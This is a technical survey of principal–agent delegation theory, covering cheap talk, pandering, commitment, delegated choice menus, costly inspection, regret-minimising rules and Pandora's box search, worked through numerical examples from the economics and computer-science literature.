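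If the agent seldom has just one project and the principal's worst project is not also the agent's least favourite, a principal who could commit to one permitted set would do better than this, and one who could commit to a plan for all the rounds would do better still.

### Listening and then deciding

In the budget problem, commitment fails slightly differently. With a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, a manager who asks for 0.5 reveals that the best budget for the firm is 0.4, so the chief executive would then like to grant 0.4. If nothing prevents this, the manager's request is only cheap talk.

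In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an informed party who communicates in this way reveals only which interval the state lies in. An exact report would not be credible, because the manager would add 0.1 to it if the chief executive believed it.

When all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely and b is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, which we can call "low" and "high". The manager says "low" if s is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The chief executive responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A manager with s = 0.3 wants 0.4, exactly halfway between these budgets, and so is indifferent between the messages. The expected loss is

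(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 ≈ 0.031.

This loss is much smaller than the 0.083 from deciding without any report, but three times the 0.010 from giving the manager full freedom. An equilibrium with three messages is impossible because one with n messages requires 2n(n − 1)b to be less than 1, and for n = 3 it is 1.2. There is always another equilibrium, in which the manager's messages mean nothing and the chief executive ignores them.

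As the bias shrinks, messages become more precise, but only slowly. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives the loss for a small bias b as roughly b/3 with cheap talk and b² under full freedom. If b is 0.01, the manager can use seven different messages, but the firm's loss from listening is still about 33 times its loss from letting the manager decide.

Dessein (2002) concluded in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a principal should hand the decision to a better-informed agent instead of asking for advice, unless their conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the uniform example, full freedom is better until b reaches about 0.29. Above that, the chief executive does better to fix the budget at 0.5, since advice is already useless (even two messages require b to be below 0.25). Dessein also found that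 keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

The result depends on the principal having many possible decisions. In *Accept or Reject*, the principal can only approve or turn down a single project. If the principal has no information of its own, persuasive advice then leads to the same outcome as delegation. The agent recommends the project exactly when the agent would have approved it under delegation, and the principal follows the recommendation.

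### Ruling decisions out beforehand

Many principals have only limited power to commit. Kolotilin, Li and Li study a principal who can rule out some decisions in advance but remains free to choose among the rest after hearing from the agent. In their example of university tenure, a university commits to either promoting or dismissing a lecturer at the end of a trial period, but it doesn't commit to following the department's recommendation.

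In the budget example with b = 0.1, their formulas give five budgets for the chief executive to keep, namely 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Suppose the manager asks for 0.5. The chief executive can infer that s is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the ideal budget would be 0.4. But 0.4 is no longer available, and 0.3 and 0.5 are equally far from it, so the chief executive may as well grant the request. Because the manager can rely on this, the request conveys much more information than "low" or "high" did.

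| Bias b | Listening, then deciding freely | Ruling out budgets, then deciding | Full freedom for the manager | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0113 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0482 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |

The table shows the expected loss in each case. Ruling out budgets recovers most of what the chief executive loses by being unable to make promises, and above a bias of about 0.2 it leads to a smaller loss than full freedom. Kolotilin and colleagues find that the principal should sometimes keep fewer decisions than it could, because adding another decision can force the principal to place them so awkwardly that the agent hardly ever recommends some of them.

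### Pandering

An agent may distort its advice when the principal is free to reject it, even if the two agree about which option is better. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies a case in which their interests conflict only over the status quo. Suppose a university department recommends one of two candidates to a dean. Each candidate is worth as much to the dean as to the department, but only the department knows how much. The first is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. The dean could instead spend the salary on something worth 5.2 to the dean and nothing to the department.

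If the department always named the better candidate, it would recommend the second whenever the first was worth 1. The second candidate would then be worth 5 on average, so the dean would prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Knowing this, the department would never recommend the second candidate, and the dean would learn nothing.

The best equilibrium is a compromise in which the department sometimes recommends the first candidate even though both sides think the second is better. It does this a third of the time when the first is worth 1 and the second is worth 4. Because the department recommends the second candidate less readily, its recommendation is stronger evidence that the candidate is good. A recommended second candidate is worth 5.2 on average, which makes the dean indifferent between agreeing and refusing. The dean agrees to a quarter of these appointments, but always agrees to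 appoint the first candidate. The department therefore panders to the dean by favouring the first candidate, who looks better when recommended despite being worth less on average (4 compared with 5).

| What the dean does | Dean's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Ignores the department and spends the money elsewhere | 5.20 |
| Listens to the department, then decides | 5.75 |
| Lets the department choose | 6.00 |
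| Commits to always accepting the first candidate and accepting the second one time in four | 6.08 |

The odds of acceptance in the last row are the same as in the equilibrium, but the department can now be truthful because the dean has promised to accept a quarter of the second candidates. The department no longer has to make them look good enough to accept.

Without commitment, a better alternative can hurt the dean. When its value rises from 5 to 5.5, the department panders more, and the dean's payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. The dean would then gain by giving up the alternative.

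Che and colleagues prove that, when values vary continuously and their distribution meets some conditions, full delegation is at least as good as listening to the agent's advice whenever that advice can affect which project goes ahead. They also show that some pandering remains under the best rule the principal could commit to, though less than under cheap talk, so the inability to commit is only part of the cause. The case for delegation weakens if the department also has its own favourites among the candidates. There would be no pandering if the dean could check a recommended candidate's value.

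### Where commitment comes from

The most direct way to commit is to give up the power to decide otherwise. A statute can stop a competition authority from making exceptions, and a contract can permanently transfer a decision to the agent. Che and colleagues mention investment funds that require investors to leave their money in for a fixed period. Such commitments work best when outsiders can check whether the principal has kept them. Kolotilin and colleagues point out that a court may be able to verify the final decision but not what the agent said beforehand, which is one reason it can be easier to rule out decisions than to promise to follow advice.

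A published standard is weaker than a statute because the authority that wrote it may be able to depart from it, but it tells companies what to expect and makes departures visible. Software can also enforce a rule. Kolotilin and colleagues describe companies that adjust their management software so that employees cannot make certain trades. This commits the company only as long as nobody who can override the software wants to do so.

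Another method is to give the decision to someone who will want to follow the rule. In the dean example, Che and colleagues would have the department report to an intermediary who values the alternative less than the dean does. A chief executive who wants to enforce a threshold needs someone who values the alternative more, such as a finance director with another use for the money worth 0.73. The director would refuse anything below the threshold without having to promise to do so.

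Principals who face the same decision repeatedly can also rely on reputation. Suppose the chief executive considers ten new projects in every round, each time with a new manager, and that breaking the rule once would lead all later managers to ignore it. Keeping the rule is then worth 0.83 − 0.50 = 0.33 in each later round, while breaking it brings up to 0.73 now. If a payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff today, the chief executive keeps the rule when

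0.33 × d/(1 − d) > 0.73,

which requires d to be above 0.69. A lower threshold hardly helps. A threshold of θ brings a gain of less than θ/2 per round and a temptation of up to θ, so d must exceed two thirds in any case. Most firms are more patient than that from one year to the next, but d also has to cover the chance that the chief executive leaves or the firm is sold. Later managers must also be able to find out that the chief executive broke the rule.

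In *Relational delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) apply this reasoning to the budget problem, with one long-lived principal and a series of short-lived agents. They find that for small biases, a cap is best for almost any distribution of states, and that outsourcing the decision can be best only if the principal is sufficiently impatient. Full delegation therefore looks partly like a remedy for weak commitment, which fits Dessein's comparison with cheap talk.

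If the agent also stays, the principal can reward the agent with freedom over later decisions. In a model by Li, Matouschek and Powell, a firm's owner eventually rewards good performance by delegating to the employee permanently, and punishes bad performance by taking back all decisions for good or ending the relationship. The owner puts off both the reward and the punishment for as long as possible. The firm's performance always declines over time, even with an employee who does well, because the owner eventually has to grant the reward.

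Concern for its reputation does not always make a firm keep its promises. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, notes that firms often keep informal promises because breaking them would be costly, but some break them anyway. When workers at Eastman Kodak grew worried about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company introduced a formal plan guaranteeing severance pay. The workers had less reason to trust an informal promise from a company that might soon have new owners.

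### The case for keeping some discretion

In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) shows that a binding rule can also lead to a bad outcome for the principal when nobody can check the agent's statements. A rule may have several equilibria, and most of the theory assumes that the agent will play the one the principal prefers. Iakovlev instead judges each rule by the equilibrium that is worst for the principal.

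In a variant of one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The right score is 1 for a sound bank and 0 for a weak one, and the auditor's loss is the square of the error. One bank in five is sound, and only the bank knows whether it is. Every bank wants a high score but dislikes risk, and its payoff is the square root of its score. If the auditor asks nothing, it does best by giving every bank 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.16.

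Now suppose the auditor commits to the following rule:

- A bank that reports being sound gets a score of 2/3 or 0, decided by the toss of a coin.
- A bank that reports being weak gets 1/6.

Either report is worth 0.41 to any bank, so banks have no reason to answer truthfully. If they do, the loss falls to 0.133, but if they answer at random, it rises to 0.225. Iakovlev proves that no fully committed rule can guarantee more than the payoff from asking nothing. Full discretion can't either, because cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which messages convey no information.

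Partial commitment can do better. Suppose the rule decides 99% of cases, while a human officer reads the report in the remaining 1% and gives whatever score seems right. The auditor also adjusts the rule slightly, so that reporting "weak" is worth 0.0101 more to a bank than reporting "sound". If some banks give each answer, the officer's response must exactly cancel this advantage:

0.99 × 0.0101 = 0.01 × 1.

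The 1 on the right is the largest possible difference between the officer's scores, which requires a score of 1 for "sound" and 0 for "weak". The officer gives those scores only when certain of the bank's type, so every bank must be reporting its type truthfully. The rule then uses these reports in the other 99% of cases, and the loss is again about 0.133.

The rule has to counteract the officer's influence in this way. If the auditor introduced the officer without adjusting the rule, every bank would want to give whichever answer impressed the officer more, and the reports would become uninformative. When the officer handles a larger share of cases, the rule has to counteract that influence more strongly. In Iakovlev's two-state example, the rule and the human each decide half the cases, and the agent reveals the state by always reporting the opposite of the truth. The human then acts correctly,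 but the rule takes the wrong action.

Iakovlev interprets the rule as an algorithm and the discretion as human oversight. He concludes that full automation is never the best protection against the worst case, though the human's share can be arbitrarily small. The argument doesn't depend on the human being more accurate than the algorithm.

The guarantee does not cover equilibria in which every agent sends the same message, which no rule of this kind can eliminate. Iakovlev cites experimental evidence that people tend to avoid such behaviour, but that may not reassure a principal who fears the worst. When there are more than two states, the principal can safely ask only a yes-or-no question, and the gain may be small. In an insurance example with three types of applicant, the insurer's payoff is about 0.21 without communication, 0.23 under the best guarantee and 0.27 if it can fully commit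 and applicants cooperate.

None of this justifies relaxing a threshold on proposals the principal can check, because the guarantee of half the first-best does not depend on the agent's goodwill.

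## When proposals cannot be checked or the odds are unknown

The guarantee of half the first-best holds only if the principal can check what a proposal is worth and knows the odds of finding good options. Many principals lack this ability, this knowledge, or both.

### Choosing a menu

Suppose a division needs a new machine. The manager knows how well each brand would do the job. The chief executive knows only the prices and cannot judge a machine's quality even after the manager has picked it. A threshold on x is then useless, and the chief executive can only exclude certain brands.

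Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study this problem in *Simple Delegated Choice*. The principal knows each option's fixed bias b but not its value x, and the agent's payoff is y = x + b. For the machine, x is quality minus price and b is the price, because the manager wants quality but doesn't pay for it. The principal chooses a menu, and the agent takes the option on it with the highest y.

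The best menu may fall far short of the first-best. Suppose there are ten machines, each with a one in ten chance of being worth 1 to the firm and otherwise worth nothing, and the manager's biases towards any two machines differ by more than 1. The manager then takes the machine with the largest bias on the menu, whatever its value, so the firm gets 0.1 on average. The first-best is the chance that at least one machine is worth 1, which is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A chief executive who could check the machines would get all of this by accepting only a machine worth 1. If there are n machines, each with a one in n chance of being worth 1, the best menu's share of the first-best shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as n grows.

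Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare simple menus with the best possible menu. Even the best menu is hard to find, because forty options already allow more than a trillion menus. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which was already known to be NP-complete. They turn each number into an option whose rare good and bad outcomes depend on the number's size, so that anyone who finds the best menu can tell whether an equal split exists.

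If the values are independent, a simple menu that permits every option whose bias is below a well-chosen limit still secures at least a third of what the best menu would. In the machine example, this limit is a price cap.

1. Values are never negative, so the manager can always get at least B. Any option the manager takes from the best menu therefore has x + b ≥ B, which makes it worth at least B − b to the firm. Let D be the average of B − b over the manager's choices, and S the average of whatever the firm gets beyond that. The best menu is worth S + D.
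2. Suppose the chief executive permits every option with a bias of B or less. The manager's payoff is at least as high as before, and no more than B of it is bias. The firm therefore gets at least S.
3. Now suppose the limit is B − D/2. The danger is that it admits a decoy, an option that the best menu leaves out but that the manager likes. If the decoy gives the manager at least B, the manager always gets at least B from options with a bias of at most B − D/2, which leaves at least D/2 for the firm. If the decoy gives the manager less than B, it never draws the manager away from an option on the best menu. The options within the limit then still bring the firm at least D/2, because those above it account for at most half of D.
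4. The best menu is thus worth no more than the payoff from the higher limit plus twice the payoff from the lower one. The better of the two limits must secure at least a third of it.

A limit on bias can guarantee at most one third of the best menu's value. In an example with five options, the best menu excludes two decoys, and any limit loose enough to allow the options on the best menu also allows a decoy. When the good outcomes have a 10% chance, the best menu is worth 0.27 and no limit gives more than about 0.10. The ratio of the two values approaches three as the good outcomes become rarer.

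The guarantee also fails if the agent has an outside option of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid, such as keeping the old machine. A limit on bias may then secure only about 1/n of what the best menu would. Khodabakhsh and colleagues' example has a ladder of good options with a decoy beside each rung. Any limit that allows a given rung also allows its decoy, which the manager prefers to every lower rung, so the firm benefits from only one rung at a time. The example requires extreme values, though. With ten rungs, the best option can be worth a billion when the best menu is worth about 1 on average. If ρ is the ratio of the highest possible value to the best menu's average, the loss is at most a factor on the order of log ρ/log log ρ, which grows very slowly.

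*Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that gets as close as desired to the best menu, with or without an outside option. Its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size, though a closer approximation takes longer. The problem had been difficult because, when two options are almost equally attractive to the manager, a tiny change decides which one the manager takes, and the firm's payoff may jump.

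These ties provably matter little under the best menu, because the firm earns most of its payoff when the manager also does well. Without an outside option, the worst tenth of outcomes for the manager contribute at most a fifth of the firm's payoff. Two independent options rarely reach the top of the manager's range together, so the algorithm can ignore ties there and handle the rest approximately. A firm that can run the algorithm therefore has little reason to settle for a third of the best menu's payoff, although even the best menu may earn far less than the first-best.

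### Paying to check a proposal

Many principals can check a proposal at a cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) let the agent say anything about the options. The principal can inspect any option at a known cost c, which may differ between options, or adopt one without inspecting it. The principal doesn't know what the agent wants, so they judge each rule by how it performs with the worst possible agent.

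Suppose there are 100 projects, each with a 1% chance of being worth 100 to the firm and otherwise worth nothing, and inspecting one costs 1. A chief executive who inspects projects alone gains nothing on average, because finding a good one takes an average of 100 inspections. Adopting a project without inspecting it brings 1 on average. If the chief executive instead asks the manager to propose one project, inspects it and adopts it only if it is worth 100, the firm's average payoff rises to about 63. The manager has such a project 63% of the time and otherwise proposes nothing, because a proposal that will be rejected brings the manager no gain.

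The manager proposes only good projects because the chief executive will inspect them. The chief executive would therefore like to skip the inspection and save its cost, but a manager who expected this would propose a favourite project regardless of its value and claim it was worth 100.

Asking for a proposal fails badly when inspection is expensive. If it costs more than any project is worth, the chief executive does best to adopt the project with the highest average value. The first-best is then out of reach, as it was with menus, so the benchmark is the best rule without lotteries. Assuming that asking the agent is free, Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the principal can secure at least a third of this benchmark with the better of two simple rules:

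- Adopt the option with the highest average value, without asking or inspecting. Call this average A.
- Ask for one proposal, inspect it, and adopt it if x − c reaches a threshold. Let N be the average of the largest x − c among the options, counting negative amounts as zero. Subtracting the costs turns the problem into the one with free checking, so a suitable threshold secures at least N/2.

No rule can do better than A + N against the worst agent. The proof uses an agent who most prefers the options that cost least to inspect. If the principal adopts an option after inspecting something that costs at least as much to inspect, its net gain is at most that inspected option's x − c, and these cases contribute at most N. Otherwise, the principal has not inspected the adopted option, and the agent's messages reveal nothing about its value. These cases contribute at most A. The better of A and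 N/2 is at least a third of A + N, which gives the guarantee of one third. The guarantee rises to one half if every option costs the same to inspect.

Consulting the agent may also carry a fee. If it is a quarter of N, the guarantee falls from a third to a quarter. When the fee is high enough, the principal can get about half of the benchmark by inspecting alone, but there is no general guarantee for fees in between. Random inspections might also save money, because the risk of one could deter false claims. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave rules for random inspection as an open problem.

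### Limiting regret when the odds are unknown

Suppose the chief executive can check any proposal for free but knows nothing about the odds. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) notes that no rule for a single agent can then guarantee any fixed share of the first-best, though competition between agents can restore a guarantee.

In a simple example, the manager has a modest project worth 1 to each party, and may also have a superb one worth 1,000 to the firm but only 0.001 to the manager. If the chief executive permits the modest project, the manager proposes it even when the superb one is available, and the firm gets a thousandth of the first-best. If the chief executive forbids it, the firm gets nothing when the modest project is the only one. A lottery hardly helps, because the manager will prefer the superb project only if the chief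 executive accepts the modest one at most one time in a thousand. The firm then gets only a thousandth of the first-best when the modest project is the only one. More extreme values make this share as small as we like.

A principal who cannot guarantee a share can still limit the absolute loss if project values have an upper limit. Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, define the principal's regret as the value of the best available project minus the average payoff under the rule. They look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, allowing each payoff to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

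Without a lottery, the best rule is to accept every project worth at least 0.5 to the firm. The firm then loses at most 0.5, because it either gets a project worth at least 0.5 or had none available worth that much. No other rule without a lottery guarantees a smaller loss, because the manager may have a project worth 0.5 to the firm and 1 to the manager. If the rule permits that project, the firm loses 0.5 when the manager also has a project worth 1 to the firm. If the rule forbids it, the firm loses 0.5 when the manager has no other project.

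A lottery reduces the worst-case regret if the agent always gains something from an accepted project. Let k be the least that a project can be worth to the agent. Under Guo and Shmaya's best rule for single proposals, the principal always accepts a project worth at least 1/(2 − k) to the principal, and accepts any other project with probability k/y, where y is its worth to the agent. When k is 0.5, the cut-off is two thirds. Among projects below the cut-off, the chief executive approves one worth 1 to the manager half of the time and one worth 0.6 five times in six. Proposing any of these projects is therefore worth 0.5 to the manager on average. A project above the cut-off is worth at least that much and is always accepted, so a manager who has one proposes it instead. The worst-case regret falls from a half to a third.

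Guo and Shmaya argue that firms' approval procedures can have the same effect as approving investments at random, though few firms do so deliberately. They cite a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers, which describes an employee who knows several ways to cut the energy costs of a heater but can advocate only one. Division headquarters decides on projects below $1 million, while larger ones go to a corporate committee. The employee has noticed that the committee wants enthusiastic support from several levels of management, which is hard to get for cost-cutting. He or she therefore proposes a small project. The larger project's lower chance of approval counteracts the temptation to propose it.

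This also suggests how an employee can know a firm's approval rates even when the firm doesn't know the odds for a particular decision. The employee has watched the committee decide many unrelated proposals, but few of them would help the committee predict the value of a new combustion technology.

### Asking for several projects

If k is zero, a lottery over single proposals does not help, and the worst-case regret stays at 0.5. But Guo and Shmaya show that asking for two projects can reduce it to 0.25. Suppose the manager has a pet project worth 1 to the manager and 0.5 to the firm, and may also have a project that is better for the firm, worth 0 to the manager and 1 to the firm. If the manager shows only the pet project, the chief executive accepts it half the time. If the manager shows both, the chief executive tosses a coin between them. The manager expects 0.5 in either case, so loses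 nothing by showing both. The firm's regret is 0.25 whether or not the better project exists.

With an extra project, the chief executive can toss a coin between two projects instead of between a project and a refusal, which is a worse alternative. The extra project helps only if the chief executive tosses the coin. If the chief executive always chooses the better project when the manager shows both, the manager will show only the pet project unless the chief executive always refuses it when it is shown alone. The regret is then 0.5 again, as with single proposals.

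A principal who knows how many projects the agent has can gain by demanding to see them all, even without a lottery, because each proposal is evidence of which projects the agent has. Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof that one proposal is enough leaves out such evidence because it assumes that the agent can send any message, regardless of which options it has.

Two projects are enough to minimise worst-case regret. The agent proposes the principal's favourite and the project that would give the agent the highest payoff if proposed alone. Proposing more can improve the outcome in some cases but not in the worst case. To gain from the second proposal, the principal must be able to commit to sometimes choosing the worse of the two projects. Guo and Shmaya find that if the principal can commit only to refusing everything, it does no better than when the agent proposes a single project.

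Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, return to a principal who knows the odds, and let the agent disclose any part of what it has. They assume that the possible sets of options are nested, so that a more capable agent has everything a less capable one has and more. The following projects fit their model:

| Project | x (firm) | y (manager) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office refit | 2 | 5 | Always |
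| New product | 8 | 9 | Half the time |
| Supplier deal | 10 | 1 | Whenever the new product is |

The chief executive would like to choose the supplier deal when it exists, but the manager would then get 1 for showing all three projects and 5 for showing only the refit. The best rule accepts the refit if the manager shows nothing else. If the manager shows all three, the chief executive tosses a coin between the new product and the supplier deal. The coin toss again gives the manager 5 on average, and the firm 9.

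| Rule | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Best rule without a lottery | 5.0 |
| Best lottery over single proposals | 5.2 |
| Best lottery when the manager can show everything | 5.5 |
| First-best | 6.0 |

Gan and Li prove that the best rule takes one of two forms over any range of capability. Either the principal chooses as if it had known the options all along, or it gives the agent the same payoff however much more the agent discloses. The constant payoff is needed only where the principal's own favourite would leave a more capable agent worse off. They suggest that this may explain why some organisations treat people the same even as their proposals improve, and don't fully exploit those proposals. The result relies on nested sets of options, so it does not apply if one manager might have only the refit and another only the supplier deal.

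### Budgets without probabilities

The budget problem changes less when the probabilities are unknown, because the losses are already limited. Suppose a firm enters a new market and the chief executive does not know which levels of demand are likely. As before, the best budget s lies between 0 and 1, the manager wants s + b, and the loss is the square of the error. The chief executive now wants to minimise the largest expected loss across all states.

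He and colleagues show that a rule without a lottery cannot bring the worst-case loss below b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller. Any such rule that responds to the manager's information lets the manager choose their preferred budget, s + b, in some state. A cap of 0.9 was best for a bias of 0.1 when all states were equally likely, but it doesn't improve the worst case, because the manager still overspends by 0.1 when demand is low. The chief executive may as well give the manager full freedom if b is at most 0.5, and otherwise fix the budget at 0.5.

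The chief executive can do better by choosing the limits at random. With b = 0.5, the chief executive could fix the budget at 0.25 with probability one third and otherwise let the manager choose between 0.5 and 1. The fixed budget does the most harm when demand is high, and the free choice does the most harm when demand is low, so mixing them reduces the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

Under the best rule, the manager can always choose a default budget of b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)). The chief executive also randomly draws the floor and ceiling of a range of higher budgets that the manager may choose from, with a gap between the default and the range. In some draws, the manager gets no range and must take the default.

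| Bias b | Worst loss without a lottery | Worst loss with the best lottery | Default budget | Lowest floor above the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0594 | 0.244 | 0.256 |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 | 0.355 | 0.445 |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 | 0.408 | 0.592 |

The gap in the permitted budgets keeps the manager at the default when demand is low. When the bias b is 0.5 and there is no demand, the manager wants a budget of 0.5, which is midway between the two nearest permitted budgets. The lottery is worth using only when the bias is large. At b = 0.1, it reduces the worst loss by about 0.01%.

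He and colleagues also describe a version closer to ordinary budgeting. The chief executive announces the floor, the manager decides whether to apply for a larger budget, and the application succeeds with a fixed probability. They suggest that such rules could help explain why firms' investment tends to be either very low or fairly high.

Their paper merges independent work by two teams. One team's earlier paper, *Prior-Free Delegation* by McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), explains how the lottery discourages a manager from exaggerating demand. Both parties dislike an unpredictable budget because their losses grow with the square of the gap between the budget and the one they want. The rule makes the budget less predictable as the request rises, which deters exaggeration much as a fine would.

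McGovern and colleagues also let the bias change with the state. If the bias grows with demand, the best rule may give the manager full freedom where the disagreement is small, use lotteries for higher requests, and treat all the highest requests alike. With a cautious manager, who responds too little to demand, the chief executive instead makes moderate budgets uncertain, even at the level of demand where both parties want the same budget, so that more extreme budgets become attractive.

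When one manager sets several budgets, a chief executive who knows the odds can sometimes gain by limiting the total instead of each budget. McGovern and colleagues find that this advantage disappears in the worst case if the parties' preferences are similar enough across the budgets, so the chief executive can treat each budget separately.

### Learning the threshold from experience

A principal who delegates the same kind of choice many times can start without knowing the odds and learn from the proposals. Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues let the principal announce a new permitted set in each round. They measure the total shortfall relative to the best fixed rule the principal could have chosen with full knowledge.

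Suppose the manager has the original three projects available every year: the building (worth 2 to the firm), the packing line (7) and the supplier deal (10). The chief executive starts by permitting everything and gets the building. The next year, the chief executive accepts only projects worth more than 2, so the manager proposes the packing line. The year after that, only the supplier deal is worth more than the last project, so the manager proposes it. When the chief executive then asks for more than 10, the manager has nothing to propose. From then on, the chief executive accepts projects worth at least 10, and the firm gets the supplier deal every year. Compared with getting that deal from the start, the firm has lost 8 + 3 + 0 + 10 = 21 in total.

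This works only if the manager considers only the current year. A patient manager would propose nothing in the second year. The chief executive would conclude that the building was the best project available and permit it from then on, which gives the manager 9 a year instead of 1. If the manager cares about later rounds as much as the current one, no learning method can stop losses from growing in proportion to the number of rounds.

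If the manager is somewhat impatient, the chief executive can discourage deception by reacting slowly to proposals. Suppose the manager's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the manager values each round at 90% of the one before. If the chief executive waits 70 rounds before using what a proposal reveals, any gain from deception comes so late that it is worth less than 0.01 to the manager today.

Reacting slowly still fails if the projects the firm wants are worth almost nothing to the manager, because the manager then loses little by hiding them. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the necessary delay grows as the manager's smallest payoff shrinks, and that no method works when that payoff is extremely small.

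If new projects arrive at random each round, the principal has to try different thresholds and track their average results. If the agent thinks only of the current round and there is a single best threshold, the total shortfall over T rounds is of the order of √(T log T). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but cutting it to a tenth takes more than a hundred times as many rounds.

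## Costly search, several agents and combined choices

In the previous section, the principal bore the inspection costs. Here the agent must pay to investigate each option during its search, so the principal's rule influences which options the agent investigates as well as which one it proposes. To measure the loss from delegating, we need to know how well the principal could do by searching alone, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979.

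### Weitzman's index

In Weitzman's problem, a searcher knows the probability distribution of the prize v in each of several closed boxes. Opening a box costs c. The searcher may keep only one prize but, unlike the gambler in a prophet inequality, chooses the order in which to open the boxes and can go back to any open box.

Weitzman gives each box an index z, the value at which

E[(v − z)⁺] = c.

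A box's index is the value z at which a searcher who already has a prize worth z is indifferent about opening the box, because the average improvement equals the cost. For example, if the prize in the box is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 and the cost is 0.02, then (1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z is 0.8. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of index and stop once the best prize so far exceeds the index of every closed box or only boxes with a negative index remain.

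According to the survey *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), Postl was one of the first to apply these ideas to delegation. In 2004, Postl found a condition under which delegating a search of two equally costly boxes loses nothing.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg consider options whose payoffs everyone knows, but which may turn out not to be feasible. The agent has to investigate an option, at a cost of c, to learn whether it is feasible. If p is the chance that it is, the principal's index is x − c/p. The agent ranks the options by y − c/p instead. Suppose the manager could investigate three projects:

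| Project | x (firm) | y (manager) | Chance that it is feasible | Cost of investigating | Firm's index | Manager's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier contract | 10 | 4 | 50% | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Software system | 7 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Showroom | 3 | 9 | 80% | 0.8 | 2 | 8 |

The manager pays for the investigations, but Kleinberg and Kleinberg also subtract the cost from the principal's payoff because they regard it as waste. A chief executive searching alone would start with the supplier contract, and the firm would get 5.9 on average. A manager free to choose starts with the showroom, and the firm gets 2.6. If the chief executive permits only projects with an index of at least 5, the manager starts with the software system and the firm gets 5.

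The threshold has to apply to the index, not to x. A project worth 20 to the firm would pass almost any threshold on x, but if it were feasible one time in ten and cost 1.8 to investigate, its index would be 2, the same as the showroom's.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that a suitable threshold on the index guarantees the principal at least half of what they could get by searching alone. Investigating a project brings px − c on average, which equals pz, so the project is equivalent to a free one that is worth z whenever it is feasible, as long as the searcher always takes a feasible project after finding one. The manager does so because no remaining project could be worth the cost of investigating it. The proof for free options therefore applies with z in place of x.

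If the agent can investigate only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32% of the value of the best search. The principal first picks a fixed list of options of the right length, which keeps at least 63% of that value, and then applies a threshold to the list, which keeps half of the 63%.

### Who pays for the search

The guarantee of one half depends on each option having only one possible payoff if it is feasible. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) shows that the guarantee fails when payoffs are uncertain.

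Suppose there are ten projects, and each costs 0.95 to investigate. A project is worth 10 to the firm one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Independently, it is worth 1,000 to the manager one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. Either party therefore gains 0.05 on average from investigating a project, if that party can be sure of getting the project afterwards. A chief executive working alone would investigate projects until one was worth 10 or all ten had failed. This takes about 6.5 investigations on average, so the firm gains about 0.33.

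If the chief executive accepts only projects worth 10 to the firm, the manager's expected gain from an investigation falls to about 0.1, well below the cost, so the manager doesn't search. The chief executive therefore has to permit projects that are worthless to the firm too. But the manager is looking for a project worth 1,000 to the manager, and won't stop after finding one worth 10 to the firm. If the chief executive permits two projects, the manager nearly always investigates both, and the cost of the second cancels the firm's gain. The chief executive does best by permitting a single project, for a gain of about 0.05. With n projects of this kind, the firm gets on the order of 1/n of what it could get alone.

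Bechtel and colleagues then try other ways of dividing the cost:

| Cost arrangement | Share of what the principal could get alone |
|---|---|
| Costs count against both parties, and each option is simply feasible or not | At least 1/2 |
| Costs count against both parties, and payoffs are uncertain | Can fall to the order of 1/n |
| The principal pays everything | Can fall to the order of 1/n^(1/4) |
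| The principal pays everything, but delegation halves the cost of searching | At least 1/2 |
| The principal chooses how to split each cost, and knows the odds of the agent's payoffs | At least 1/8 |
| The principal chooses the split, but knows nothing about the agent's payoffs | Can fall to the order of 1/n^(1/4) |

If the firm pays all the search costs, the manager no longer needs the prospect of a bad project as a reward for searching, but also has no reason to economise. Lower search costs solve the problem in this case, as when an experienced contractor can search for less than the principal. If the costs reduce both parties' payoffs, the problem remains even when delegation cuts them by a constant factor, however large.

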